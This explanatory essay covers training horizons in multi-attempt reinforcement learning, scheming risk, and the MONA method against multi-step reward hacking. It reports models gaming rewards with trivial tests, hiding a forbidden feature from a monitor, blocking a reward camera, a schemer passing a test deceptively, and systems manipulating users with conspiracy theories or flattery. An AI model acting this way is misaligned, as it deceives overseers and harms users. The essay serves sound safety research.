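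Multi-attempt training with a long horizon adds a reason for concern because it reinforces giving up reward on the current attempt whenever that leads to more reward overall. Ordinary single-answer training never involves this tradeoff. The model might learn to make the tradeoff only within the attempts it has left, or it might learn a broader preference for sacrificing immediate gains for later ones. Carlsmith considers scheming especially plausible if developers deliberately train models to optimize over long periods, and suggests shorter tasks as one way to reduce the risk.

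The opposing argument is that training rewards nothing after the trial, so a goal that extends beyond it gets no direct support. Training also penalizes such a goal whenever pursuing it reduces reward within the trial. In Carlsmith's example, a model that spends its five minutes writing a letter urging future generations to solve the problem scores worse than one that works on the problem.

Multi-attempt training might even teach a model when to stop giving up immediate reward for later reward. The earlier agent, which can take 1 or give 10 to the next day, could be trained on its total reward over a three-day trial that starts without a gift. Giving on the first two days and taking on the third earns 0 + 10 + 11 = 21. Giving on all three earns 20, and taking on all three earns 3. Training therefore favors giving up reward for a later day only if that day is within the trial.

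This works only if the agent can tell which day it is. Otherwise it has to use the same probability of giving, $c$, every day, and its expected total is

$$3(1-c) + 20c = 3 + 17c$$

The best choice is then to give every day, even though the last day's gift goes to someone outside the trial. Hiding the end of a trial can therefore lead a model with no long-term goal to act as though the trial continued.

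The schemes differ in how much they tell the model about when its attempts will end. Chung and colleagues tell the model how many attempts remain. ORBIT's system prompt mentions several episodes and a fixed total budget of steps. LaMer's published prompts include past reflections but do not state how many episodes remain, so the model would have to work this out.

But the model learns only a narrow lesson from the end of a trial. The board is gone after the third game of Minesweeper, so exploring it further gains nothing, and the model learns not to. Training never makes the model choose between winning the current game and helping itself in some unrelated future, so it neither encourages nor discourages concern for that future. A player who wanted to win as many games as possible over a lifetime would play these three just as well as a player who cared only about these three.

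Carlsmith proposes testing for such goals directly. Developers could offer a model the chance to give up coins now for more coins after the episode, and train it to refuse. He is more optimistic about this test if it is run before the model understands that it is in training. A schemer that understood the test could refuse the trade to pass, and the training would reinforce the refusal without changing the goal.

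Time limits from training may also carry over badly to real use. A model might measure a trial in tokens, moves or attempts, which have no fixed relation to calendar time, so three attempts could take minutes in a game but months in a research project. Carlsmith thinks this uncertainty makes a model's goals more likely to extend past the episode in some sense.

Longer trials could matter even if no model schemes. A model whose only goal is reward within the episode can still deceive its overseers to get it, and Carlsmith notes that this is a particular concern when episodes are long. Extending the horizon from one attempt to three gives such a model more room to plan.

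### MONA: foresight without later credit

Multi-attempt schemes with long horizons reward an early step for what it makes possible later. A group at Google DeepMind proposed the opposite. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, reward each step only for its immediate result and for an overseer's judgment of how useful it will be. The name stands for "Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval". Ordinary training maximizes the current reward plus later ones, while MONA maximizes

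$$r^{I}(s_i, a_i) + r^{A}(s_i, a_i)$$

Here $r^I$ is the immediate reward for action $a_i$ in situation $s_i$, and $r^A$ is the overseer's approval. The overseer can be a person, a learned model or a hand-written rule, but must not base approval on what happened after the action. This restriction would rule out a progress reward based on forced answers, because those answers result from the reasoning before them.

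MONA is meant to prevent *multi-step reward hacking*, in which a model earns high reward through an unwanted plan whose steps work only in combination. A simple example is a model that fails its first attempt on purpose to collect a bonus on the second. Farquhar and colleagues prove, in a causal model of ordinary reinforcement learning and MONA, that an ordinary agent has an incentive to control every later state and reward, while a MONA agent has an incentive to control only the current state and reward, including the current approval.

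SCoRe's per-attempt credit is already myopic in this sense, though it has no approval term. Adding one could reward a first attempt for helping the retry. In the earlier programming example, a probing first attempt passes 30% of the time, and a direct one passes 50%. Suppose an overseer who understands the probe predicts that a retry will pass 90% of the time after a failed probe and 50% of the time after a failed direct attempt. If approval for a failed attempt equals the predicted chance of a successful retry, the average reward is 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.9 = 0.93 for the probe and 0.75 for the direct attempt, so the model learns to probe. If the overseer doesn't see how the probe helps and predicts 50% for both, the probe's average reward falls to 0.65, and the model learns to make the direct attempt. MONA can therefore teach a model to sacrifice early success only when the overseer can see how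 doing so helps later attempts.

### What MONA prevented, and at what cost

Farquhar and colleagues tested the method in three settings designed to provoke multi-step hacking. In one, Gemini 1.5 Flash wrote tests for a programming problem and then a program to pass them. The model was rewarded for writing correct tests, but not for covering the problem well. Under ordinary training, it learned to write correct but trivial tests, such as a set in which every answer was the same, which a program could pass by always returning that answer. Its measured reward rose, but its programs did badly on a separate set of high-quality tests.

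With MONA, the model no longer earned credit for writing easy tests when its later program passed them. It scored lower on the training reward but much higher on the separate tests. The researchers ran each method with ten random seeds.

In the loan setting, the applicant's nationality helped predict how the loan would perform, and a monitor checked the model's notes for mentions of it. Ordinary training taught the model to hide the nationality in its notes and use it in the decision. In a small grid world, the designers wanted the agent to score with one block, but it learned to obstruct the camera its reward depended on and then score twice. MONA prevented both behaviors. The environments were deliberately simple, and the two with language models had only two steps each.

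Approval based on better foresight led to better behavior, although even noisy approval could work well. When approval depended on actual outcomes, multi-step hacking could return, even though each step was trained only on its own reward.

The main drawback is that a MONA agent will not learn good strategies that its overseer fails to recognize. Farquhar and colleagues point to a move in AlphaGo's second game against Lee Sedol that looked like a mistake to expert players but turned out to be brilliant. An overseer would probably have rejected it. In early 2025 they presented MONA as preparation for much more capable systems, and did not recommend it for the systems of that time because they judged the danger from those to be limited.

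MONA also doesn't prevent single-step hacks, so a model can still win approval by misleading the overseer about the current action. It doesn't guarantee a short-sighted model either, because the model may have goals from other parts of its training, and approval for apparently far-sighted actions might itself teach long-term goals. Carlsmith similarly argues that, in general, rewards based on a good forecast of the future can train a model to pursue distant results even though each incentivized episode is short.

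### Short horizons and influence over people

The horizon also affects whether a system gains from changing the people who judge it. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) describes the horizon as a useful but imperfect way to manage that incentive. In the paper's example, a system can show conspiracy theories to a user named Bob. Bob dislikes the first one, which gives a reward of −100, but it turns him into a believer, and each later one gives 100. If leaving Bob alone gives 0, influencing him yields more total reward once the horizon is longer than two steps. Discounting can also remove the incentive, since over an infinite horizon influencing Bob yields more only if the discount factor is above 0.5.

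A one-step horizon protects Bob only while he is still skeptical. If he already believes, showing him another theory earns 100 immediately, so the system will keep doing it. Carroll and colleagues show that, under weak conditions, a system rewarded by people's judgments at each moment always has incentives to influence them if its horizon is long enough. But shortening the horizon can create different incentives. For example, a system has an incentive to flatter a user today and lose their trust next month only if it ignores next month's reward.

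The same trade-off would arise if a person, instead of a program, graded a model's repeated attempts. With a long horizon, the model could gain from a first attempt that lowered the person's standards for the second. Crediting each attempt only with its own grade would remove that incentive, but the model could still gain within each attempt by telling the person what they wanted to hear.
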